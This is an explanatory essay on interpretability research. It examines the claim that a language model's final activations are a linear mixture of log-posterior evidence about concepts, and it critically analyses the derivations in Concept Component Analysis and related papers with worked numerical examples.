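# How evidence about concepts may combine linearly in a neural network's hidden activations

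## Activations, concepts and evidence: the ideas needed

On one recent account of large language models, the numbers that such a network computes at its last layer are approximately a weighted sum of the evidence that a text gives about many separate concepts, such as its tense, its language or its mood. A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might follow. On the way from text to prediction it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and nobody designs those lists to be legible. Interpretability research tries to find out how they relate to things a person would recognise. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, give their answer as a formula:

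$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1 \mid x);\ \dots;\ \log p(z_\ell \mid x)\big] + b$$

Here $x$ is the text, $f(x)$ is the list of numbers, and $z_1$ to $z_\ell$ are the concepts. Each $\log p(z_i \mid x)$ is a column with one entry for each value the concept can take, and the semicolons mean that these columns are stacked into one tall column. The mixing matrix $A$ is a table of weights and $b$ is a list of constants, and both are the same for every text. If tense has three possible values, and sentiment and language have two each, the tall column has seven entries and $A$ has seven columns, one per concept value. Liu and colleagues derive the formula from a theorem about next-token prediction that holds under idealised conditions.

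### From activation to next word

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) writes it as a function that maps each text to a point in $d$-dimensional space, where $d$ is the number of neurons in the layer. Treating activations as points lets researchers talk about directions, distances and flat surfaces.

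The last activation has a definite job. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token $y$ in its vocabulary it stores a vector $g(y)$ of the same length as $f(x)$. To score a token, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This is their inner product, $f(x)^\top g(y)$. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

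$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

If "king" scores 2, "queen" scores 1 and every other token scores so low that it hardly counts, the model gives "king" a probability of about 0.73 and "queen" about 0.27. The total in the denominator is the same for both words, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

$$\log \frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2 \mid x)} = f(x)^\top\big(g(y_1) - g(y_2)\big)$$

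So the logarithm of the ratio between any two token probabilities is exactly linear in the last activation. This follows from the architecture, so it holds even for an untrained network. Training might add a link to meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proves that if the differences $g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})$, $g(\text{woman}) - g(\text{man})$ and so on all point the same way, then the activation's component along a single direction determines the log-ratio between the female and the male word in every such pair, up to a scale that varies from pair to pair.

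Multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix and applying the matching inverse transformation to every activation leaves all the scores, and therefore the softmax probabilities, unchanged. Park and colleagues point out that the training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it does not distinguish between these versions of the network. The angle between two directions may therefore have no particular meaning. Sums are safer to interpret, because an activation that is a sum of contributions in one version is a sum of the transformed contributions in every other.

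### Concepts and posteriors

Liu and colleagues define a concept as a discrete hidden variable behind a text. It takes one of a few values, each corresponding to something a person could name. The values of tense, for example, might be past, present and future. They assume that an unknown process first sets the values of all the concepts, then produces the text and the token that follows it. The concepts may depend on one another in any way. Park and colleagues define a concept more narrowly, as "any factor of variation that can be changed in isolation", and consider only concepts with two values. They therefore treat English-to-French and English-to-Russian as two concepts, which cannot vary independently. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the three languages can be values of a single concept.

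The concept values are hidden, so they have to be inferred from the text. The posterior $p(z_i = v \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $z_i$ has value $v$ given the text $x$. For example, the tense is still undecided after "The ship", but adding "sank" makes the past tense almost certain. The posterior is defined by the process assumed to generate the text. It is the probability a reader would assign if they knew exactly how often each setting of the concepts gives rise to each text. A trained network may or may not compute anything close to it.

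The formula uses the natural logarithm of the posterior, which is 0 for a probability of 1, about −0.69 for 0.5, and about −4.6 for 0.01. A value that the text makes certain therefore enters the sum as zero, and a value that the text rules out enters as a large negative number. In interpretability work, by contrast, zero usually means that a concept is absent.

Log-odds are easier to read. They are the logarithm of the ratio of two posteriors, or equivalently the difference between two entries in the tall column:

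$$\log \frac{p(\text{past} \mid x)}{p(\text{present} \mid x)} = \log p(\text{past} \mid x) - \log p(\text{present} \mid x)$$

The log-odds are zero when the past and the present are equally likely given the text, positive when the past is more likely and negative when the present is more likely. For a concept with only two values, the log-odds determine both probabilities.

### Why the evidence comes in logarithms

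Suppose that one product review in five is negative. Before anyone reads a given review, the odds that it is negative are 1 to 4. The review turns out to contain the word "refund", which is three times as likely to appear in a negative review as in a positive one, and the phrase "never again", which is eight times as likely. Statisticians call these multipliers likelihood ratios, or Bayes factors. If the two clues are independent once the type of review is fixed, Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by each ratio in turn:

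$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 3 \times 8 = 6$$

The posterior odds are 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86. In natural logarithms the multiplication becomes an addition:

$$-1.39 + 1.10 + 2.08 = 1.79$$

The word "refund" adds 1.10 to the log-odds of a negative review whether it comes before or after "never again", but its effect on the probability depends on what the reader already knows. If the reader meets "refund" first, it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.43, a rise of 23 percentage points. If "never again" comes first, the probability is already 0.67, and "refund" adds only 19 points.

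This depends on the clues being independent. If people who write "never again" have usually asked for a refund already, then the multiplier for "never again" should come from reviews that contain "refund", and it might be 4 instead of 8. The final odds would then be 3 to 1. Log-odds still add, but the amount to add for one clue depends on the other.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) apply the same arithmetic to the behaviour of language models. They write the log posterior odds of a concept as the log prior odds plus the log Bayes factor, and treat the examples in the prompt as the clues.

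Bayes's rule adds up clues about one concept, whereas the mixing formula adds up the contributions of different concepts inside an activation. No rule of probability requires a network to store concepts additively. A network could represent good log-odds for both tense and sentiment and still encode tense one way in negative reviews and another way in positive ones.

### Three meanings of "linear"

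The linear representation hypothesis is the view that networks store concepts linearly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as "not one hypothesis but a family of claims". Bigelow and colleagues distinguish three claims: a simple classifier can read a concept off the activations, moving the activations along some direction changes the model's output, and the activations are an additive mixture of such directions.

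Reading comes first because it is the easiest to test. The usual tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a concept's value from labelled activations. A successful probe shows that the information is accessible in the activations, but it may also have picked up something correlated with the concept. Park and colleagues give the example of a collection in which the French texts are mostly about men, so a probe for gender could rely on the language. A successful probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information. For this reason, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and hold that an intervention is needed to establish whether the network uses it.

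Steering is such an intervention. A researcher adds a multiple of some vector to the activation while the model is running and checks whether the output changes. Bigelow and colleagues build their vectors by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. If adding a vector reliably makes the output more cheerful, the later computation responds to that direction, but this doesn't show that the original activation was a sum that included a cheerfulness term.

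In the mixing formula, the activation is a sum of concept contributions. This is the remaining claim, and the only one at issue here. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple version, in which the hidden state equals the sum of one vector for each concept present. The important property is additivity, which means that each concept's contribution does not depend on the other concepts.

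Researchers make this precise with counterfactual pairs, which are inputs meant to differ in the value of only one concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, call a representation additively linear if changing a concept from one value to another shifts the activation by the same vector in every counterfactual pair. They also define a weaker condition, in which the shifts all lie along one line but may differ in length. The mixing formula is a little less strict than additive linearity because it combines degrees of evidence, so two pairs must produce the same shift only if they change the log-posteriors by the same amounts.

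A probe can read a concept perfectly from activations even when the concept does not combine additively with others. Suppose activations have two entries. Among positive reviews, present-tense texts have activations (0, 0) and past-tense texts have (1, 0). Among negative reviews, present-tense texts have (0, 1) and past-tense texts have (1, 5). A probe that checks whether the first entry exceeds one half gets the tense right every time. But changing present to past adds (1, 0) in a positive review and (1, 4) in a negative one, so the contribution of tense depends on sentiment.

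Conversely, an activation can be a sum of concepts' contributions even when no weighted sum of its entries can measure how strongly a particular concept is present. For example, if three concepts contribute the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and at most one of them is present in any text, a lookup table can identify the concept without error. But a weighted sum that measures only the third concept would have to give 0 for the first two vectors, and any such sum also gives 0 for (1, 1). Garg and colleagues show that if at most $k$ out of $m$ concepts are present at once, a number of neurons proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough when any decoding method is allowed. When the decoding has to be linear, the number required grows roughly with the square of $k$.

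Crowding of this kind probably happens in real networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes single neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to separate these concepts. An SAE is a second network, trained to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary, where each feature has its own vector. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) mentions a dictionary with 13 million features. Because an SAE rebuilds an activation by adding vectors, the method assumes additivity.

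### Where the linear idea comes from

The intuition is older than today's language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of an early neural language model, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen". According to Lee and colleagues, that finding held up unevenly. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test, but under 30 per cent in a larger and more varied one. These older systems gave each word one fixed vector regardless of context, but the choice of test set still matters today.

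Probing extended the idea to deeper networks. Garg and colleagues trace it to work from 2016, in which linear classifiers could extract the content of an image more and more easily from the later layers of vision models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists findings from 2023 that language models represent place and time linearly, and that a direction in them separates true statements from false ones. An experiment from the same year shows that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how a concept is defined. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at identifying whether a piece was black or white, but reached 99 per cent at identifying whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

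The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became popular after researchers at Anthropic used it in 2022. Two years later one of them, Chris Olah, acknowledged in Anthropic's updates that their definition had combined two claims: that each feature is a single direction, and that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah considered the second more fundamental. Researchers have since found counterexamples to the first, including the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle in some language models' activations.

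A direction shared by many examples of a concept can still be specific to one kind of input. Sonthalia and colleagues searched 46 vision models for a direction matching the step from "two" to "three" in pictures of dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. They found a consistent direction within each kind of picture in every model, but it carried over to another kind at better than chance level in only 46.9 per cent of comparisons.

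The main mathematical arguments for linear structure start from the softmax, so they apply only to the activation that feeds it. But Lee and colleagues observe that in experiments, linear structure is usually clearest in the middle layers, and they list the reason for this among the field's open problems.

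## How next-token prediction could produce a linear mixture

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a task defined without reference to concepts such as tense or sentiment. An argument for the mixing formula therefore has to show how good predictions lead to a weighted sum of evidence about concepts. The most direct argument takes two steps. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) write the last activation as a weighted sum of log-posteriors for whole combinations of concept values, plus a remainder that they argue is negligible. In *Concept Component Analysis*, an overlapping team then replaces the combinations with separate concepts. The algebra is exact until the remainder is dropped. The stated conditions are not enough to justify dropping it or splitting the combinations into separate concepts.

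### Step one: combinations of concept values

A configuration is a combination of one value for each concept, such as "past, negative, English". Three tenses, two sentiments and two languages give twelve configurations. The joint posterior $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of a configuration given the text. Taking its logarithm for every configuration gives a column with twelve entries, whereas the column of separate log-posteriors in the mixing formula has seven.

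The derivation begins by writing the process assumed to generate text as a probability model:

$$p(x, y) = \sum_z p(z)\, p(x \mid z)\, p(y \mid z)$$

In this model, the text helps to predict the next token only by revealing the configuration. This asks a lot of the concepts. After "The capital of France is", the configuration has to contain whatever makes "Paris" likely, so the list of concepts must run far beyond the few attributes that a researcher would think to label. If the model holds, the probability of the next token is a weighted average over configurations:

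$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

Liu and colleagues also assume that training has succeeded completely, so that the softmax probabilities equal the true ones. This takes enough data, a flexible enough network and effective optimisation. Even then a network could fall short, because an activation has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, and may not have room for every pattern of probabilities. If the match is exact, the two expressions for $p(y \mid x)$ are equal:

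$$\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{Z(x)} = \sum_z p(y \mid z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the total in the softmax's denominator. Taking logarithms makes the left side linear in the activation, but leaves the logarithm of a sum on the right, which does not split into separate terms. Bayes's rule gets around this. For any configuration that is possible given the text and the token,

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid z)}{p(z \mid x, y)}$$

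The left side does not contain $z$, so the equation holds for every such configuration. It also survives taking logarithms and averaging over configurations. Liu and colleagues use the weights $p(z \mid y)$, which describe how often each configuration lies behind the token $y$ in general, whatever the text:

$$f(x)^\top g(y) - \log Z(x) = \sum_z p(z \mid y) \log p(z \mid x) + b_y - h_y(x)$$

The term $b_y$ averages $\log p(y \mid z)$ and is the same for every text, while $h_y(x)$ averages $\log p(z \mid x, y)$ and so depends on the text.

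The next move is to write this equation for a token $y_j$ and for a reference token $y_0$, and to subtract one from the other. The awkward $\log Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\big(g(y_j) - g(y_0)\big)^\top f(x) = \sum_z \big[p(z \mid y_j) - p(z \mid y_0)\big] \log p(z \mid x) + (b_{y_j} - b_{y_0}) - (h_{y_j} - h_{y_0})$$

Each such equation is one linear measurement of the activation, and $d$ independent measurements determine all $d$ of its entries. For example, suppose that an activation has two entries, that the token-vector differences are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and that the right-hand sides come to 1 and 2. The first entry must then be 0.5 and the second 1.5. In general, let the columns of $G$ be the $d$ token-vector differences, and let the rows of $Q$ be the differences in square brackets. Inverting the matrix gives

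$$f(x) = (G^\top)^{-1} Q\, \big[\log p(z \mid x)\big]_z + b - (G^\top)^{-1} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ collects the differences $h_{y_j} - h_{y_0}$. Without its last term, this would be a linear mixture of the log-posteriors of configurations.

This equation is exact for any weights in the averaging step, so its exactness alone doesn't show that the mixture accounts for much of the activation. Suppose every token is possible under every configuration, and we use the same weights for all tokens. Then the rows of $Q$ are zero, so the mixture vanishes and $h(x)$ contains everything that varies with the text, although the equation is still exact. Splitting an activation into a mixture and a remainder is therefore informative only if the remainder is small compared with the mixture.

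### Conditions on the tokens and the text

Inverting $G^\top$ requires $d + 1$ tokens whose vector differences point in $d$ independent directions. Liu and colleagues call this the diversity condition. It is mild because random initialisation and noisy training make it practically impossible for the differences to span fewer than $d$ dimensions.

*Concept Component Analysis* reports a check on three Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers drew a large random sample of tokens, took one as the reference, and greedily picked others so that their differences from it were as independent as possible. They then computed the singular values of the resulting matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches or shrinks vectors along each of $d$ perpendicular directions. A singular value of zero would rule out an inverse. In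 all three models the values declined smoothly and became very small only in the last few directions. The inverse therefore exists, but it multiplies by the reciprocals of the singular values, so a singular value of 0.01 magnifies an error in its direction a hundredfold.

The other conditions in *I Predict Therefore I Am* are meant to make the remainder small. One is approximate invertibility, which requires that the text and the next token together identify the configuration with near certainty.

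$$1 - \max_z p(z \mid x, y) = \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \to 0$$

Another limits how much the reference tokens may differ in what they reveal about the concepts. It measures this difference by total variation distance (TV), half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. TV is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p(z \mid y_j),\, p(z \mid y_0)\big) = o\!\left(\frac{1}{|\log \epsilon|}\right)$$

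The notation means that the distance, multiplied by $|\log \epsilon|$, must go to zero. This is a balancing act. As the text and token settle the configuration, the logarithms of the rejected configurations' probabilities become large and negative, and the tokens have to become more alike to compensate. Finally, a coverage condition says that swapping one reference token for another must hardly change the log-posterior of any configuration:

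$$\sup_z \big|\log p(z \mid x, y_j) - \log p(z \mid x, y_0)\big| \le \delta, \qquad \delta \to 0$$

With these conditions, Liu and colleagues bound each entry of $h(x)$ by roughly $2\,\mathrm{TV}\,|\log \epsilon| + \delta$.

They estimated this bound using linear probes for 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had assembled, such as verb to past tense, singular to plural and English to French. They scaled the 27 predicted probabilities to add up to one and used the result in place of the posterior. The largest distance from a reference concept was 0.294, and the largest product with $|\log \epsilon|$ was 0.086, which they describe as small. But the condition requires $\epsilon$ to be near zero, and their estimate was 0.7473. The product was small because 0.7473 is close to 1, where the logarithm is close to zero. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and the same distances, the largest product would be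 1.35. The scaling also treats the 27 concepts as mutually exclusive, although a text can be both French and in the past tense.

Two other checks rely on the accuracy of linear classifiers, or probes. In a simulation with three hidden binary variables, the probes became more accurate as the researchers added observed variables, which made the hidden ones easier to infer. In Pythia models, probes for most of the 27 concepts did well on held-out words, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the remainder is small. But a probe can be accurate even where concepts do not combine additively, so the remainder could still be large.

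Revisions to *I Predict Therefore I Am* have also changed the result of the first step. According to *Concept Component Analysis*, the earlier theorem required activations to have as many entries as there are configurations. Twenty concepts with two values each already have 1,048,576 configurations. The paper was a poster at ICLR 2026, and its abstract on the conference website describes an invertible linear transformation, consistent with the earlier theorem. The revised text requires only $d + 1$ suitable tokens and no longer calls the transformation invertible. This is more realistic, but it means that many different sets of joint log-posteriors can produce the same activation.

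### Step two: separate concepts

Even a perfect mixture over configurations would not be a mixture over concepts. The log probability of the past tense under the joint posterior is the logarithm of the summed probabilities of all configurations with the past tense. In general, no weighted sum of the configurations' log probabilities equals this.

*Concept Component Analysis* therefore adds what it calls informational sufficiency, the condition that the text almost determines the concepts. In symbols, the conditional entropy goes to zero:

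$$H(z \mid x) = -\sum_z p(z \mid x) \log p(z \mid x) \to 0$$

Entropy measures uncertainty. In bits, which use logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. If the text leaves no doubt about any concept, the joint posterior equals the product of the separate, or marginal, posteriors. The proof extends this to texts that leave a little doubt:

$$p(z \mid x) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{\ell} p(z_i \mid x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log p(z \mid x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} \log p(z_i \mid x)$$

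For two concepts with values 0 and 1, the four joint log-posteriors would then be sums of marginal ones:

$$\begin{bmatrix} \log p(0,0 \mid x) \\ \log p(0,1 \mid x) \\ \log p(1,0 \mid x) \\ \log p(1,1 \mid x) \end{bmatrix} \approx \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \log p(z_1{=}0 \mid x) \\ \log p(z_1{=}1 \mid x) \\ \log p(z_2{=}0 \mid x) \\ \log p(z_2{=}1 \mid x) \end{bmatrix}$$

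The matrix of zeros and ones, $S$, is the same for every text. Substituting it into the result of step one gives the mixing formula, with $A = (G^\top)^{-1} Q S$.

Liu and colleagues checked informational sufficiency by training a probe for each of the 27 concepts on the activations of single words, such as "accept" and "accepted". They measured the entropy of each probe's predictions, using three random splits into training and test words. The entropy was typically between 0.1 and 0.3 bits in the 70-million-parameter model. It was mostly below 0.15 bits in the two larger models, and Liu and colleagues conclude that these models' activations almost determine the concept.

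This support is weaker than it appears from the numbers. The theorem concerns the joint entropy of all the concepts, which can be large even when each concept's entropy is small. Twenty-seven independent concepts at 0.1 bits each would have a joint entropy of 2.7 bits. The word pairs were also designed to show the concept being tested, whereas in running text a model has to make predictions at points such as "The ship", where the tense is still open. Finally, the check measures a probe's confidence rather than its accuracy.

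### Why near-certainty is not enough

A larger difficulty is that the low-entropy assumption, even when exactly true, does not justify the factorisation. For example, the review "What a wonderful hotel!" could be positive or negative, and sincere or ironic. The reader is almost certain that it is positive and sincere. There is a 1 per cent chance that it is negative and ironic, and the other two combinations are nearly impossible. The marginal probabilities of "negative" and "ironic" are then both 0.0101.

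| Combination | True probability | Product of marginals | True logarithm | Sum of marginal logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, sincere | 0.9898 | 0.9799 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Negative, ironic | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −9.19 |
| Positive, ironic | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | −9.21 | −4.61 |
| Negative, sincere | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | −9.21 | −4.61 |

The joint entropy is only about 0.084 bits, well within the range that Liu and colleagues report for single concepts in the larger models, but the approximation is good only for the top row. It underestimates the probability of the negative, ironic reading by a factor of about 100 and overestimates the probability of each mixed reading by about the same factor.

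The proof doesn't account for this because it measures the approximation error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the errors in the log-probabilities, weighted by the true probabilities. The divergence here is about 0.08 bits because the large errors are in very improbable combinations. The mixture in step one instead weights each log-posterior by an entry of $Q$, which depends on the tokens and not on the text. An improbable combination's low probability therefore doesn't reduce the effect of an error in its log-posterior, and the error carries into the mixture unless the entries of $Q$ happen to cancel it.

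Greater certainty makes the error larger. Suppose that the negative, ironic reading has a probability of 0.0001 and that each mixed reading has the square of that probability. The joint entropy falls to about 0.0015 bits, but the error for the negative, ironic reading doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. If the probabilities keep shrinking in this pattern, the entropy approaches zero and the error grows without limit.

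If the concepts are independent given the text, the factorisation is exact at any level of certainty. A different assumption also leads to an additive formula. Suppose that the evidence itself separates, so that the probability of the text is a product with one factor for each concept:

$$p(x \mid z) = \phi_1(x, z_1) \cdots \phi_\ell(x, z_\ell)$$

Bayes's rule then gives

$$\log p(z \mid x) = \sum_i \log \phi_i(x, z_i) + \log p(z) - \log p(x)$$

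The term $\log p(z)$ is the same for every text, so it becomes part of the constant $b$. The term $\log p(x)$ is the same for every configuration and cancels, because each row of $Q$ adds up to zero. The mixture is now additive even if negative reviews are ironic far more often than positive ones. It adds up the text's contribution to each concept before the link between the concepts is taken into account, like the Bayes factors for "refund" and "never again", instead of the log-posteriors of separate concepts.

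### A condition that shrinks the wrong term

The mixing formula over separate concepts also inherits the remainder from step one. To remove it, *Concept Component Analysis* relies on a regularity condition:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p(z \mid y_j),\, p(z \mid y_0)\big) = o\!\left(\frac{1}{\big|\log\big(1 - e^{-H(z \mid x)}\big)\big|}\right) \quad \text{as } H(z \mid x) \to 0$$

Under this condition, the more completely the text determines the concepts, the more similar the reference tokens must be in what they indicate about those concepts. Liu and colleagues consider this natural because a token usually involves only a few concepts and each concept can appear in many tokens. The paper states the condition in its main text but omits it when restating the theorem in the appendix.

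The proof then cites a lemma, D.3, for the claim that the remainder vanishes. What the lemma states is

$$\sum_z \big[p(z \mid y_j) - p(z \mid y_0)\big] \log p(z \mid x) \to 0$$

The lemma covers the mixture, which is the term that the theorem keeps. It does not cover the remainder, which contains $\log p(z \mid x, y)$ in place of $\log p(z \mid x)$. Read literally, the proof shows that the kept term goes to zero before multiplication by the matrix inverse, and it gives no bound on the remainder.

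This is more than a labelling error, as a small example shows. Suppose that one text in a hundred is a legal contract, that "the" is equally common in contracts and elsewhere, and that "any" is twice as common in contracts. The probability that a text is a contract is then 0.01 given "the" and 0.0198 given "any", a difference of only 0.0098. Between a text that is almost certainly a contract and one that is almost certainly not, the difference is almost 1.

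| Certainty about each text | Difference in log-odds of a contract | Difference in the kept term | Actual difference in log-ratio of "any" to "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.39 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| 0.999 | 13.81 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 0.999999 | 27.63 | 0.27 | 0.69 |

At a certainty of 0.999, the kept term accounts for about a fifth of the actual difference, and the remainder for the rest. If only one text in ten thousand were a contract, the tokens would be more alike, as the condition requires, but the kept term would differ by 0.0014 while the actual difference would still be 0.69.

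The last column also shows a limit of the mixing formula. The softmax makes log-ratios exactly linear in the activation, so the activation's component along $g(\text{any}) - g(\text{the})$ has to follow that column. This component levels off at the logarithm of 2 because "any" is at most twice as common in contracts as elsewhere. The log-odds of a contract keep growing, so multiplying them by a fixed weight cannot give this component at all three levels of certainty.

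The best reply to the missing bound comes from the revised text of *I Predict Therefore I Am*. Its appendix does bound the true remainder, with the help of the coverage condition, and *Concept Component Analysis* could borrow that argument. But the coverage condition is much stronger than it looks. By Bayes's rule,

$$\log \frac{p(z \mid x, y_j)}{p(z \mid x, y_0)} = \log \frac{p(y_j \mid z)}{p(y_0 \mid z)} - \log \frac{p(y_j \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)}$$

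If the left side is within $\delta$ of zero for every configuration and every text, the log-ratio of the two tokens can differ by at most $2\delta$ between any two texts. In the contract example, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.69. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the ratio of the probabilities of "any" and "the" must become the same after every text, and so must the ratio for every other pair of reference tokens. Liu and colleagues explain the condition as applying only to configurations relevant to the text and token, which would be a weaker requirement, but their bound averages over every configuration that the reference token allows.

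Multiplying by the inverse matrix does not fix the argument. The entries of $G^\top f(x)$ would vary by at most $2\delta$ from text to text, so the inverse has to stretch some directions by a factor of about $1/\delta$ for the activations to vary by an ordinary amount. It can stretch a remainder of size $\delta$ by the same factor, so the kept term and the remainder may both end up at ordinary size. A proof of the formula would have to show that the remainder shrinks faster than the kept term, and neither paper shows this. The record of *Concept Component Analysis* lists only one version, from 28 January 2026, so no revision addresses the problem.

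### Where the formula would hold exactly

A gap in a proof doesn't make its conclusion false, and there is an idealised case in which the mixing formula is exact. Suppose that "was" is possible only in the past tense and "is" only in the present, and that tense is the only concept that affects how probable they are. Then $p(\text{was} \mid x)$ is a constant times $p(\text{past} \mid x)$, and the same goes for "is" and the present:

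$$\log \frac{p(\text{was} \mid x)}{p(\text{is} \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(\text{past} \mid x)}{p(\text{present} \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

The softmax makes the left side linear in the activation. If $d$ independent comparisons between tokens all had this form, each for a single concept, the whole activation would be a linear function of the log-posteriors of separate concepts. This would hold even if the text had not already determined the value of any concept, and even if the concepts depended on one another.

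This case is the opposite of the one the regularity condition describes. No configuration is compatible with both "was" and "is", so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. The formula therefore works best for concepts that the next token reveals, and worst for concepts, like the contract, that only change the relative probabilities of common words.

Real tokens lie in between. "Was" also depends on whether the subject is singular, and it appears in phrases such as "if I was you", which are not about the past. Still, the contrast suggests where to expect an approximately linear mixture. Grammatical tense, number and language often restrict which words can come next, while genre or sincerity usually shifts many probabilities a little. Most of the 27 test concepts are differences in word form or language, so success on them would not show that the formula extends to concepts like genre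 or sincerity.

### An explanation from gradient descent

In both derivations, Liu and colleagues work out what properties a perfectly trained model must have, without considering how training produces them. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, also start from hidden concepts behind the text, but their explanation depends partly on the training process. They study concepts with two values and ask why pairs of tokens that differ in the same concept should have vector differences that point in the same direction.

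Part of their answer is matching log-odds. Take the pairs "king" and "queen", and "man" and "woman". Suppose that after every text, the log-odds of the male over the female word are the same for both pairs. The softmax turns these log-odds into inner products with the activation, so

$$f(x)^\top\big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big) = f(x)^\top\big(g(\text{man}) - g(\text{woman})\big)$$

for every text. If the activations point in enough different directions, the two vector differences must be equal. No approximation is necessary, but the premise is strong. It fails if a text about a palace changes the odds of "king" against "queen" without changing those of "man" against "woman".

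The rest of the answer comes from gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. When a text fully determines a concept's value, tokens with the wrong value should have zero probability. A softmax can only approach zero, as the gap between the scores grows without limit. Many directions allow this, so good predictions alone do not determine the direction, but gradient descent does. In simple classification problems of this kind, the weights keep growing while their direction converges to the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Jiang and colleagues use this bias to argue that token pairs for the same concept end up with a shared direction, even when their log-odds do not match.

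"On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models" tested the theory on simulated data drawn from its model of concepts, and linear representations emerged in training. It also confirmed some of the theory's predictions in LLaMA-2, a large language model from Meta. The simulations show that next-token prediction and gradient descent can be enough to produce linear structure when the data have the assumed form, but they cannot show that ordinary text has that form.

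Liu and colleagues present their account as an alternative that links activations directly to the hidden concepts instead of relying on the bias of gradient descent. Jiang and colleagues' argument about gradient descent yields a common direction for each concept but does not determine how far an activation moves along it when the evidence changes. The mixing formula specifies both the direction and the distance, which must be proportional to the change in the log-posteriors. A shared direction in a trained model would therefore fit both accounts, and only measurements of the distance could support the formula in particular.

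## What the mixing matrix says

Each column of the mixing matrix $A$ is a direction in activation space for one concept value, such as "past". The derivation from next-token prediction has gaps, but it yields an explicit expression, $A = (G^\top)^{-1} Q S$, which restricts the columns more than the mixing formula alone does.

### Why a concept's columns cancel

Consider $QS$, the part before the inverse. Each row of $Q$ compares one token with the reference token, configuration by configuration, and $S$ adds up the configurations that share a concept value. Each entry of $QS$ is then a difference between two probabilities:

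$$(QS)_{j,\,(i,v)} = p(z_i = v \mid y_j) - p(z_i = v \mid y_0)$$

Suppose that the reference token is "the" and the other two tokens are "was" and "will". With invented probabilities, the entries for tense might be:

| Token compared with "the" | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was" | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.08 − 0.40 = −0.32 | 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08 |
| "will" | 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45 | 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |

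Each row adds up to zero, because the three probabilities for any token add up to one. Multiplying by $(G^\top)^{-1}$ only forms weighted sums of these rows, so the property survives, and the columns of $A$ that belong to one concept always sum to the zero vector:

$$a_{\text{past}} + a_{\text{present}} + a_{\text{future}} = 0$$

The table also shows how the columns affect the output. Adding $a_{\text{past}}$ to an activation raises the log-ratio of "was" to "the" by 0.40 and lowers that of "will" to "the" by 0.45.

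If tense had only two values, the past and present columns would be exact opposites, and the two terms would merge into one:

$$a_{\text{past}} \log p(\text{past} \mid x) + a_{\text{present}} \log p(\text{present} \mid x) = a_{\text{past}} \log \frac{p(\text{past} \mid x)}{p(\text{present} \mid x)}$$

A binary concept therefore contributes a single direction multiplied by its log-odds. For a concept with $k$ values, the same step leaves $k-1$ log-odds, each comparing another value with one fixed reference value, so the concept's contribution spans at most $k-1$ dimensions. With three tenses, two sentiments and two languages, the seven columns of $A$ span at most four dimensions.

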